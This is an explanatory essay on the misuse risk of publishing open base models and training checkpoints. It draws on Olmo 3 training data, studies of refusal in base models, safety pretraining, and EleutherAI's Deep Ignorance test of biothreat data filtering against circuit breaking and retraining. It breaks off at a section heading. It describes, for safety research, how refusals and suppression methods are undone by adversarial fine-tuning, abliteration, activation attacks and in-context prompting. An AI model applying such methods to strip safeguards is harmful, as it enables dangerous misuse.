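# Releasing base models and training checkpoints when data filtering is the only safeguard

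## Base models, training checkpoints and post-trained models

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train a model in stages and save copies of the weights along the way, and some publish weights for anyone to download. Often they publish only the finished assistant, which follows instructions and declines some requests. Others also publish the base model, which has not yet been trained to decline requests, and a few add snapshots from much earlier in training.

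Researchers want access to base models and training checkpoints because they show how abilities develop and make a cleaner starting point for new models. People who worry about misuse, especially help with biological weapons, are more wary of releasing them. A base model has not been trained to refuse requests, so any protection must come from what its developer left out of the training data. Developers usually do this by data filtering, which means removing documents on a hazardous subject before training. How well filtering can work depends on what the model learns at each stage of training.

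### From raw text to a base model

Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published nearly everything, including the data, the code and the weights from every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of two sizes. The figures here are for the larger, which has 32 billion weights.

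Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The team's corpus held 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from sources such as web pages, academic PDFs and program code, and the run stopped after 5.5 trillion. The model reads a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of p, its loss at that position is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. Training shifts the weights slightly to lower the average loss, then repeats this with new text more than half a million times. Nobody tells the model which facts matter, but it cannot predict the next line of a chemistry textbook well without picking up some chemistry, so knowledge enters the weights as a by-product.

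The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the weights at that moment, so that engineers can restart training after a crash. An intermediate checkpoint, one saved before training ends, is also a working model, though weaker than the final one.

Midtraining (some developers call it annealing) is a shorter training stage on more carefully selected data. For Olmo 3 it covered 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining volume. A little over a quarter of that was high-quality web text, and much of the rest was synthetic, such as maths problems, rewritten code and question-and-answer pairs. By the team's breakdown, about 8% was thinking traces (worked reasoning written by other models) and about 6% was instruction data (examples of requests with good replies). The team ran this stage twice with different random seeds and averaged the two sets of weights. They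 then trained on a further 100 billion tokens, including many long documents, to increase the amount of text the model can take in at once from 8,192 tokens to 65,536.

What stands at the end of all this is the base model: the model after pretraining and any midtraining, and before post-training.

The scores in the table show how much each saved copy can do. The first three columns, from Ettinger and colleagues, give averages over several maths and coding benchmarks and scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The last column comes from *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), three of whose authors also worked on Olmo 3. *How2Everything* collected 7,000 everyday procedures from web pages, on subjects from cooking to home repair. The researchers gave each model a goal, a list of materials and a number of steps, and had a judge model check the steps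 it wrote for any error that would stop the procedure from working. The score is the percentage of procedures without such an error. The judge is imperfect (it agreed with the majority of human annotators 80.5% of the time), but the test measures the ability to write down steps that work, which misuse would also draw on.

| Saved copy of Olmo 3 32B | Maths | Code | MMLU | Everyday procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
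| About 1% of the way through pretraining | – | – | – | 6.2 |
| End of pretraining | 48.4 | 29.8 | 71.7 | 31.0 |
| After midtraining | 69.7 | 39.7 | 76.9 | – |
| Finished base model | 61.4 | 39.7 | 76.2 | 38.3 |
| Post-trained assistant | – | – | – | 43.2 |

Midtraining added 21 points in maths using under 2% of the tokens, so a checkpoint from the end of pretraining is noticeably weaker than one from a few days later. The long-context stage reversed some of the maths gain. The base model already has most of the finished assistant's ability on everyday procedures.

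A developer could publish any of these copies, and the Allen Institute published all of them: the series of pretraining checkpoints, the weights at the end of each base stage, and the weights after each stage of post-training. The midtraining data needs to be filtered as carefully as the pretraining data, since the base model is trained on both.

### Why a base model only continues text

A language model generates text by repeatedly picking a likely next token and adding it to the text so far. If the text is "What is the capital of Australia?", an assistant answers the question, while a base model writes whatever would plausibly follow that line in its training corpus, which might be the answer or more quiz questions. This is because a base model is trained only to predict the next token, not to respond to a user's request.

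A small experiment by the Olmo team shows how literally a base model can reproduce patterns in its training data. Chat assistants rely on markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. When the team put these markers in the instruction data for midtraining, the resulting base model inserted them throughout its output. Its score on a test of school maths fell from 49 to 0, mostly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. The team then replaced the markers with blank lines between turns and added the markers only in post-training.

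A base model is still not hard to use. If the prompt looks like a document in which a good answer comes next, the model tends to write a good answer. Chang and colleagues tested base models by putting three worked examples before each task, and they used the same three for the post-trained models. Formatting mistakes, such as writing the wrong number of steps, dropped early in pretraining and then levelled off, while the quality of the procedures kept improving. Knowing that a base model only continues text by default therefore gives little indication of what someone can get it to do.

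### What post-training adds

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, this took about nine of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model. Post-training had three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate about 2.25 million example dialogues, many with long chains of reasoning generated by other models. In preference tuning, it saw two replies to the same prompt and learned to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it attempted tasks, mostly ones where a program could check the result, and training made successful attempts more likely.

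Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is a small part of these stages. About 86,000 of the supervised examples, under 4%, came from safety datasets. The team measured an overall safety score of 64.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. A later version, Olmo 3.1, scored 83.6 after reinforcement learning that ran about three times as long.

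Reasoning also improved, with the score on a 2025 competition maths exam rising from 66.2 after supervised fine-tuning to 78.1 in that later version, while MMLU rose only from 85.3 to 86.4. (These MMLU figures are not comparable with the ones in the table, because here the model reasons before it picks an answer.) So during post-training the model got better at using what it knew, while its exam knowledge stayed about the same.

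This fits the "superficial alignment hypothesis", a view with some following in the field that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it how to respond. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested a version of it on six base models and their post-trained counterparts. He trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states to see what information was there, and compared the results with the models' answers. When the task was to judge whether a statement containing "not" is true, the classifiers could read off the truth almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training repaired their answers. When the task was to tell human-written from AI-written German texts, post-training made the answers worse on average, though the information was there before and after. Laubrock considers the results largely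 consistent with the hypothesis as far as the representation of the text goes, but adds that the changes from post-training reach into early layers and can matter a great deal.

For misuse, the first of those tasks is the uncomfortable one. A base model that answers a question badly may still hold the answer.

Long reasoning fits the hypothesis less well. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on a reasoning model, describes a base model that had never seen reasoning traces and learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. That looks like a new skill rather than a new style. Even so, post-training seems to amplify what a model learned in pretraining, and to add little when the model learned little. Chang and colleagues took checkpoints of the smaller Olmo 3 from different points in pretraining and applied the same post-training recipe to each. Reinforcement learning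 raised scores on everyday procedures by 3.6 points for a checkpoint one-tenth of the way through pretraining and by 20.3 points for the last one.

There is less to argue about on behaviour. Microsoft's team writes that pretraining and midtraining "do not specify how the model should behave". Refusal is a behaviour, and models learn it after those stages.

### Open weights and hosted services

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can download, run and change them. The term doesn't cover the training data or the code, which is why the Olmo team calls its own releases "fully open". Some open-weight models can run without a data centre. In 2025 OpenAI announced two, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to the company's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger runs on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory and the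 smaller needs 16 GB.

The alternative is a hosted service, where the weights stay on the developer's machines and users send in requests. That arrangement gives the developer several protections:

- Monitoring. The developer can log requests, notice an account that keeps asking about pathogens, and close it.
- Input and output filters. Separate programs can screen a request before the model sees it and a reply before the user does.
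- Withdrawal. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can switch it off.
- Updates. When someone finds a trick that gets round the refusals, the developer can train against it, and every user has the new version at once.

A downloaded model has none of these safeguards. The developer never receives the requests, so it cannot log them. It can release a filter with the weights, but whoever runs them can leave it out. It can also delete the download page and publish a better version, but the old copies will still work. In its gpt-oss announcement, OpenAI says it hopes that developers who use the model will build their own systems to monitor its written-out reasoning, which can reveal misbehaviour. Many will, but someone with bad intentions has no reason to.

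### Three kinds of safeguard

Safeguards against misuse come in three kinds, and they differ in where they sit.

Knowledge removal limits what a model's weights contain. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the data before training, using keyword lists, classifiers or both. Unlearning methods try to erase dangerous knowledge from a model that has already learned it. If the removal works, the model cannot give the dangerous answer however the user asks.

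Training refusals acts on behaviour. The knowledge can stay where it is, and the model learns to decline when a request looks harmful.

Controls around the model leave the weights alone. They are the logs, filters and account checks of a hosted service.

Controls that run on a developer's servers don't apply to a base model that someone has downloaded. Refusal training is also absent, almost by definition, because it is part of post-training and a base model is the model before post-training. The line is a little blurred in practice. Olmo 3's midtraining mix includes instruction data from an earlier project whose training set had safety examples, so its base model has probably seen some refusals, but this is far from training it to refuse dependably. Companies that build products on a base model can add their own refusals and filters, and responsible ones do, but these only protect the public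 from misuse by those companies' customers. A licence can forbid misuse, but it restrains only people who are willing to comply. The remaining safeguard is the removal of knowledge, which persists after download because it is a property of the weights.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, released both the base and post-trained checkpoints of Kimi K2, as K2-Base and K2-Instruct. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), which announces the release, describes a model with about a trillion weights, pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Anyone who wants to avoid the refusals in K2-Instruct can start from K2-Base.

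OpenAI took the opposite approach with gpt-oss in August 2025. It filtered some data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards out of pretraining, taught the models to refuse unsafe requests in post-training, and published only the two finished models. Anyone who downloads them therefore gets two of the three kinds of safeguard. The refusals are more vulnerable than the filtering, and OpenAI warned in its announcement that adversaries may fine-tune open weights for malicious purposes. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training meant to remove a safeguard or restore a hazardous ability.

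K2-Base had no trained refusals to remove. For any base model, choosing the training documents is the developer's last chance to influence what strangers do with it. Does that choice determine whether the model can help someone cause harm, or only how much work that person has to do first?

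## How base models respond to harmful requests

### Willingness and ability

A model can help someone cause harm only if it answers the request and the answer is of some use. Willingness is the model's tendency to answer. Ability is what it can produce when it does, which depends on the facts in its weights and its skill in applying them. Refusal training lowers willingness, while data filtering is meant to lower ability.

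A developer could produce a "knowledgeable model" by training on everything it can collect, including detailed research on dangerous viruses, and then teaching the model to decline questions about those viruses. Another developer could produce an "ignorant model" by removing that research from the training data and skipping refusal training.

If someone downloads the knowledgeable model and asks for help with a virus, it refuses. The information is still in the model's weights, though, and only a learned habit of refusing prevents it from answering. Further training can remove that habit, and the person doing the training needs no expertise in virology because the weights already contain that knowledge.

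A base model trained on filtered data will still answer a harmful request, but it will probably mix textbook biology with plausible fabrications, and a reader without training may not be able to tell them apart. To get real help, the downloader has to find the missing information and give it to the model through further training or in the prompt. An experienced virologist might be able to do that, but would have the least need for the model's help.

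Testers often give a model a list of harmful requests and count how many it declines. This test would rank these releases the wrong way round, since the knowledgeable model might decline 100% of the requests and the ignorant model 0%. Most studies of how base models behave rely on similar counts. They record refusals or harmful replies but rarely check whether a reply would work, so they are evidence of a model's willingness to help rather than its ability.

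### Refusals without refusal training

An appendix to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states that base models "do not refuse harmful requests". Later that year, Kissane and colleagues reported in a LessWrong post, *Base LLMs refuse too*, that some do. They gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions and 3% of harmless ones. Their chat versions refused 90% of the harmful ones.

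A base model can pick up refusals by imitation before anyone trains it to refuse. The prompts presented each instruction as a message to an assistant, and in text about assistants a refusal often follows a harmful request. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted many conversations with it online, and newer corpora can include them. Some developers also add assistant-style material on purpose. Commenters on the post quoted the technical report on Qwen2, whose developers mixed instruction data into pretraining and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the text.

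Assistant transcripts in the training data don't explain LLaMA 1's refusals so well. Its corpus predates ChatGPT, yet it refused about half of the harmful instructions. Its refusals were short and blunt, and it often responded that it didn't understand the request or wasn't capable of it. One suggestion in the comments is that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that" are very common on the internet. Pythia 12B, an older model with a public corpus, refused 13%. So assistant transcripts probably explain the polished refusals of newer base models better than they explain refusals in general. Tests can also overcount refusals by including responses like "I'm sorry, I don't know how", which express a lack of ability rather than a lack of willingness.

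Newer tests by three research groups show how much base models differ. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful prompts before and after post-training. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested base models from three families on direct harmful requests. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tested a model from the Allen Institute's OLMo family on 60 harmful prompts, first as a base model and then after each stage of post-training.

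| Base model | Refusals before post-training | Refusals after post-training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | few | nearly all | *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 98–99% | *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* |
| Ministral | 29.5% | – | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
| Llama | 47.5% | – | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
| Qwen | 97.5% | – | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |

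The Qwen base model refused about as often as a finished assistant. The developer may have included instruction data in pretraining, but outsiders can't inspect the corpus to confirm it. The two Llama rows probably describe the same model. If so, differences in the requests, the wording around them and the rule for counting refusals were enough to double the result.

Studies of models' internal states suggest why post-training can teach refusal so easily. In the 2024 appendix, chat models' internal states differed consistently between harmful and harmless requests, and this difference works as a signal for refusal. The same signal appeared in the corresponding base models, so a base model already separates harmful requests from harmless ones, even if it doesn't reliably decline them. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that moral understanding, the kind a model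 uses to judge whether an action is right or wrong, also forms during pretraining and survives post-training. In the one Olmo 3 model where it tested cause and effect, refusal drew on only a narrow part of that understanding, roughly a sense of harm.

Still, post-training does more than activate a refusal signal the base model already had. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, adding the base model's refusal signal to the finished Llama assistant made it refuse 8% of harmless requests, while adding the assistant's own signal made it refuse all of them.

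A developer can't count on these inherited refusals to protect a release. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that people without specialist knowledge could get base models to comply with malicious instructions without training the models further.

### How the corpus shapes behaviour

A corpus can teach refusals by accident, but developers can also shape behaviour deliberately by choosing the training text. The oldest method is toxicity filtering, which removes hateful, violent, sexual or abusive text before training and should make the model's continuations less toxic. Writing a threat or an insult takes no rare knowledge, so toxicity filtering mostly affects what a model tends to write, whereas filtering virology papers is meant to limit what it can write.

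Most developers use simple filters, such as lists of banned words and web addresses, that remove a small share of the training text. Stricter filters also remove useful material, such as accounts of historical atrocities, and may leave a model worse at handling harmful requests. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Pretraining*, using small models with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then trained one model on all of it and another only on text that scored 0. Both models then went through the same post-training, including refusal training, followed by training on school maths, which is harmless but tends to weaken refusals. Afterwards, the model trained on all the text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model trained only on safe text complied with 43.8%.

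Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. A five-point gap between two small models is weak evidence for that, though another paper, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), reached a similar conclusion. Neither result is evidence against removing virology papers, because the test measured compliance, and a model can become more willing to answer harmful requests while becoming less able to help with them.

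Instead of deleting harmful text, Maini and colleagues rewrote it, an approach they call safety pretraining. It has four parts:

- A language model rewrote moderately harmful pages as explanations of what is wrong or dangerous in them. One page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture.
- The worst pages became dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. The team often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations, for variety.
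- The same dialogues became articles on ethics, in the style of ordinary educational web pages.
- A special tag marked harmful passages, so that the model learned to associate the tag with such content.

Adding the rewritten pages to the safe text lowered the rate of harmful replies, again measured after the maths training, to 33.6%. The rate then fell to 25.1% with the refusal dialogues, 20.0% with the ethics articles and about 8% with the tags. The effect was already visible before post-training. Given the opening of a harmful text, the ordinary base model continued it harmfully 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained one 11%. The tags also allow a generation procedure that drops continuations likely to turn harmful, but this protects only people who choose to run it.

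Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied when to introduce safety material in a pretraining run of 600 billion tokens in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* Under ordinary sampling, the safest base models trained on safe text alone for the first 20% or 60% of the run, before safety material was introduced. The least safe model trained only on safe text throughout, which is partly unsurprising because it never saw written refusals like those the others learned from. Its general ability was only slightly lower, averaging 36.1% on seven benchmarks against 37.2% for the model that had safety material from the start. On a trivia test, however, it scored 6.0% against 12.7%, which suggests that it had missed some facts.

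A stricter filter can reduce accuracy on harmless questions much more. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world in which drugs lead to good or bad health outcomes, and trained tiny models (135 million weights) on statements about it. They treated a statement as harmful only if it started with a bad outcome and named a drug that causes it, since a poisoner would ask for that information. When they removed only those statements, the models could still work out many forbidden answers from ordinary facts about side effects, and two kinds of attack on the models' refusals succeeded 30.6% and 43.2% of the time. Removing every mention of a bad outcome made the attacks almost always fail, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

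Real corpora are far messier than this, and real filters aren't limited to two settings. But the difficulty is general, because harmful knowledge often follows from harmless knowledge, and a filter strict enough to remove it also removes useful facts. Li and colleagues propose inserting short safety verdicts throughout the corpus so that the model learns to check its own output. This cut the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2% and kept accuracy at 75.0%.

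*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) found that refusals from safety pretraining only partly survive tampering. Refusals taught alone were the most fragile, and a combination of measures held up better.

Safety pretraining has a clear advantage for developers who publish base models, because the refusals are already in the base model and downloaders can't avoid them by choosing it over the assistant. But the method deliberately keeps the facts, because Maini and colleagues wanted models that know about terrible things and handle them responsibly. That seems right for history. For dangerous viruses, it produces a model that still has the dangerous knowledge, though its refusals are harder to remove.

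### Why a base model is hard to test

Asking a base model directly is a poor way to find out whether filtering its training data has removed an ability. Wang and colleagues report that base models respond to a plain question by repeating it, inventing further questions, adding background, or answering in a form that people don't find helpful. Sometimes they just write "I don't know". An examiner who grades these replies will conclude that the model lacks knowledge it may have. The Olmo team's score of zero on school maths, which came mostly from stray formatting, is an extreme case.

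Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how a base model responds. Kissane and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when they used the format of its own chat version, but behaved much better after a slight change to that format. Qwen's base model had no trouble with its chat format. For Pythia, adding a standard introduction about a helpful and polite assistant to the prompt raised refusals from 13% to 100%. Testing tools often assume a chat model, and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, warns in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* that its tests may need adapting for base models.

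Testers therefore use formats closer to what a base model does in pretraining. Take a harmless question, such as which organ produces insulin.

In a multiple-choice test, the prompt contains the question and four labelled answers, and the software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. The test is quick and easy to score, and its results can be compared across models. But the model has to connect each letter with the text beside it, and weak models or early checkpoints may fail at that even when they have learned the answer. Scores can also overstate what a model has learned, because guessing alone gets 25% on average, and ruling out two implausible options raises that to 50%.

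In a fill-in test, also called a cloze test, the model never sees the list of options. The software attaches each candidate answer to the question in turn and measures how probable the model finds it as a continuation. Longer answers have lower total probability simply because they contain more tokens, so testers usually take an average. For an answer of n tokens,

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n,

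where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the question and the tokens before it. Suppose one answer has two tokens with probability 0.5 each and another has four with probability 0.6 each. The total probabilities are 0.25 and about 0.13, which favours the short answer, while the average favours the long one. A fill-in test demands no skill with letters and gives the model no chance to compare options. Its weakness is that wording affects the score. A model may know that the pancreas makes insulin and still find an answer improbable because it uses an unusual phrase, or prefer a wrong answer because it is a common one.

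Few-example testing puts several solved questions before the real one to show the model what kind of reply should follow. It works with either format and with open-ended questions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* placed two true and two false statements, all labeled, before the statement the model had to judge, and this was enough for a base model to reply with "TRUE" or "FALSE". Examples from another subject show the form of the answer without revealing its content. The result can still depend on which examples the tester picks.

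Of the three formats, I expect a multiple-choice test to overstate ability most easily, and an open question without examples to understate it most. A low score in one format is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Low scores in several formats are stronger evidence, especially if the developer has also trained a second model in the same way on the unfiltered corpus. The same awkward prompt handicaps both models, so a gap between their scores suggests that removing the documents caused the difference.

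Even a good prompt may not bring out everything a model can do. Laubrock could use classifiers to recover the right answer from the internal states of base models that answered badly. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* who tests models for dangerous abilities reported, from experience and without published data, that further training gets stronger answers than prompting, even when the model has stopped refusing. A careful test of open weights has to include further training, because anyone who downloads them can train them further.

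## A filtered language model tested against retraining

The most direct way to measure what filtering achieves is to train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with a subject removed, then try to teach the filtered model that subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. The team came from EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and publishes language models, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They skipped instruction tuning because their tests required single answers rather than conversation, so the models they attacked are base models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) published a revised version at ICLR, a machine learning conference, with most of the exact scores in the appendices.

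### The filter

The team wanted to remove what it calls biothreat proxy knowledge: facts about pathogens and laboratory methods that are harmless in themselves but closely related to the knowledge needed for biological weapons. Using this proxy let the team publish its models and most of its methods.

The team began with 24,453 scientific papers that experts had labelled as relevant. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of these, then removed terms unrelated to biological risk. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers came from the relevant ones. This left a blocklist of 6,178 terms, including the names of virus families and "bioinformatics".

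The first stage of the filter is a text search that runs on ordinary processors and takes very little compute. A document with fewer than two blocked terms goes straight into the training corpus, and 91.58% of pretraining documents and 90.64% of midtraining documents passed this way.

The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that reads each flagged document and estimates the probability that it concerns the unwanted subject. In the team's example, the blocklist flags a line advising people to cover their coughs because it mentions pathogens, and the classifier lets it through. Nearly all the labelled examples were scientific papers, but a web corpus also contains lectures, news articles and exam questions, so the team had a language model rewrite papers in those forms. They trained the classifier on 198,184 documents in total.

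Running both filtering stages on the whole corpus, including building the classifier, took 0.83% as much computation as training the language model. About half of that went to generating example documents for the classifier. The 0.83% figure should fall for larger models, because they take more computation to train while filtering the same text takes the same amount.

The team trained several models with different combinations of the two stages, and the study centres on two of them:

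- The strong filter discarded everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents.
- The weak filter treated the pretraining corpus in exactly the same way, but in midtraining it let the classifier overrule the blocklist. It removed 4.96% of the midtraining documents and filled the gap with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, so that the amount of scientific text stayed similar.

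The classifier was not applied to the pretraining corpus for either model. The two differ only in the last 50 billion of their 550 billion training tokens. An unfiltered baseline had the same design, with 6.9 billion weights, and was trained on the same number of tokens. To reach that number, the filtered models were trained on a small part of their corpus again.

Both filters discarded a lot of harmless text. The weak filter removed midtraining documents including a Wikipedia page about a college basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, a news report on oil prices and a programmers' discussion of software copy protection. On a test set that mixed labelled papers with web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was relevant. Relevant documents are much rarer in a real corpus than in that test set, so most of the discarded text was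 probably harmless. The classifier was also strict, discarding any document with a passage that had more than about a 1% chance of being relevant. When the team raised that threshold to 50% for another model and used both stages throughout, they discarded only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of midtraining documents.

The team preferred to remove too much data rather than too little. The University of Oxford's press release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, is therefore too generous in describing the discarded 8–9% as only the relevant material.

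### The WMDP-Bio test

The team tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Its 1,273 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, were written by subject experts and cover topics such as virology, the genetic engineering of viruses and the history of biological weapons. One question asks which kind of viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist would also want to know. A model with a high score has some of the background a weapon-maker would need. The test doesn't measure whether a model can plan an experiment, interpret a photograph of a culture or troubleshoot a failed procedure.

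Models can also answer many of the test's questions correctly from the options alone, which is a serious flaw here. Always picking the longest option scores 46%. The team gave three strong language models the options without the questions, and each got between 50% and 55% right, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly.

A filtered model can learn the same tricks from harmless multiple-choice questions, so its score on the full test would overstate what it knows. The team therefore built two stricter versions. The "robust" multiple-choice test drops the 405 questions where those tricks work and keeps the other 868. The fill-in test keeps the 1,076 questions that make sense without the list of options.

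### Scores before any attack

O'Brien and colleagues report the following percentages. Random guessing would score 25% in each of the three WMDP-Bio columns. The last column averages four tests of general ability, including MMLU.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, all questions | WMDP-Bio, robust | WMDP-Bio, fill-in | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 52.8 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
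| Weak filter | 41.2 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |

The filtered models do no better than guessing on the fill-in test. On the robust multiple-choice test they still beat guessing by nine or ten points. A rough correction makes the two formats easier to compare. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, its score is

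s = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (s − 0.25)/0.75.

On the robust test, k is about 24% for the baseline and 12% for the weak filter. On the fill-in test, it is about 15% for the baseline and 2% for the weak filter. So filtering removed about half of the measured knowledge on the first test and nearly all on the second. The formula counts ruling out silly options as knowledge, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, the claim that filtering brought the models down to chance needs qualification.

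The two filters performed about the same on these tests. The weak filter did slightly better on one and slightly worse on the other. With 868 questions, a score of 34% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a gap of 1.4 points is weak evidence of a real difference.

A filter that removes biology exams also removes practice with the exam format, so the filtered models may have known the biology but been worse at taking tests. To check, the team trained the baseline and the weakly filtered model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after taking out anything the blocklist flagged. Both gained about two points on the robust test and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, which is good evidence that the filtered model lacked the facts.

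Filtering had a small effect on general knowledge. MMLU fell by 0.1 points with the weak filter and 1.7 with the strong one. The weak filter's higher general average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. That test is noisy, since the unfiltered baseline scores 47.1% on it in one of the paper's appendices and 51.9% in another. The researchers also checked ordinary biology separately, using high-school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio, and filtering is supposed to lower scores there. As a result, nobody measured how much worse the models became for a virology student or a doctor. They probably did become worse, because the discarded papers included a review of infection and Crohn's disease and a study of hepatitis B patients.

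In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post summarising the study, the researchers write that they were surprised by how little harm came from removing almost a tenth of the training data. They ended up more worried about filtering too little than too much.

### Circuit breaking, the main alternative

Instead of filtering the corpus, a developer can train a model on all of it and then try to suppress the dangerous knowledge. The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which earlier work had found to be the most tamper-resistant suppression method.

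Circuit breaking adds a small set of weights to a model and trains them to change its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for later layers to use, on certain text. On harmless text, the edited model's activations should stay close to the original model's, so that the model works as before. On text about the hazardous subject, they should be perpendicular to the original model's (a cosine of zero), which scrambles the information that later layers would need. The team also tested a version with latent adversarial training, in which an adversary disturbs the activations during training to bring the unwanted answers back, and the model learns to withstand this.

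Neither version requires a chat model, and the team applied both to the unfiltered base model. The paper plots the scores without giving exact numbers, but their order is clear. Circuit breaking lowered WMDP-Bio scores slightly more than filtering did on the robust multiple-choice test, and filtering lowered them slightly more on the fill-in test. The two methods had similarly small effects on general ability. When attackers could only change the prompt, circuit breaking held up better if the prompt contained 16 solved questions, and filtering held up better against a prompt found by an optimisation program. Combining the two methods worked best overall.

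On this evidence alone, a developer might well prefer circuit breaking, which is far cheaper than training a new model from scratch. The argument for filtering depends on how the models behave after someone changes their weights.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

EleutherAI counts filtering as tamper-resistant if the filtered model still scores below the baseline on WMDP-Bio after tampering. The more training the model can undergo without closing that gap, the more resistant the safeguard. The researchers don't expect filtering to achieve tamper robustness, which would mean withstanding any amount of good training data. They hope tamper resistance is enough against people who are short of data.

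In the main test, the researchers trained each model further on the 24,453 labelled papers, the collection the WMDP-Bio questions came from. Each run went through the papers twice, for 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights). Each model had four runs, two that changed all the weights and two that changed only a small set of added weights.

Every model's score rose, including those of the filtered models. According to EleutherAI's summary, the filtered models were still noticeably below the baseline at the end of the run. The unfiltered model with circuit breaking returned to baseline level after only a little retraining. The team shows these results as curves without final scores, so the published text is no more exact than "noticeably below." That standard is also lenient, because a filtered model can recover a good part of what it lacked and still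 meet it, as long as it scores below the unfiltered one.

A second experiment explains why the two safeguards behaved so differently. The researchers repeated the retraining with encyclopaedia text unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models' scores didn't change, but circuit breaking rapidly stopped working. The knowledge must still have been in the circuit-broken model's weights, with the circuit breaker only blocking its use, and almost any further training disturbed the block. The filtered models had little knowledge to unblock, so they probably learned whatever they gained in the main test from the papers.

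This matters especially for base models, because honest users download them to train them further. A company that trains a circuit-broken base model on its own documents could accidentally remove the safeguard. To undo filtering, it would have to train the model on the missing biology.

Attackers who have the weights can also disturb the model's activations directly, without changing the weights. Filtering's one clear failure was against this attack. The attack was surprisingly effective on the filtered models in the multiple-choice format, where circuit breaking with adversarial training did better, but it didn't work in the fill-in format. The researchers suspect that it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions rather than bringing out knowledge of biology. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to this attack.

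O'Brien and colleagues claim an improvement of more than ten times over the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining, which earlier studies had generally undone within several hundred steps or fewer. This comparison is rough, because a step can involve one training example or more than a hundred. The longest earlier attack that the team lists ran for 3,000 steps. Measured by examples processed (steps multiplied by examples per step), the largest earlier attacks used at most 64,000, against 160,000 here. This was still the longest published test of its kind at the time, but by a factor of two or three. The comparison within the study is more convincing, since the same retraining defeated circuit breaking early and left the filtered models behind the baseline throughout.

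### What 300 million tokens cost an attacker

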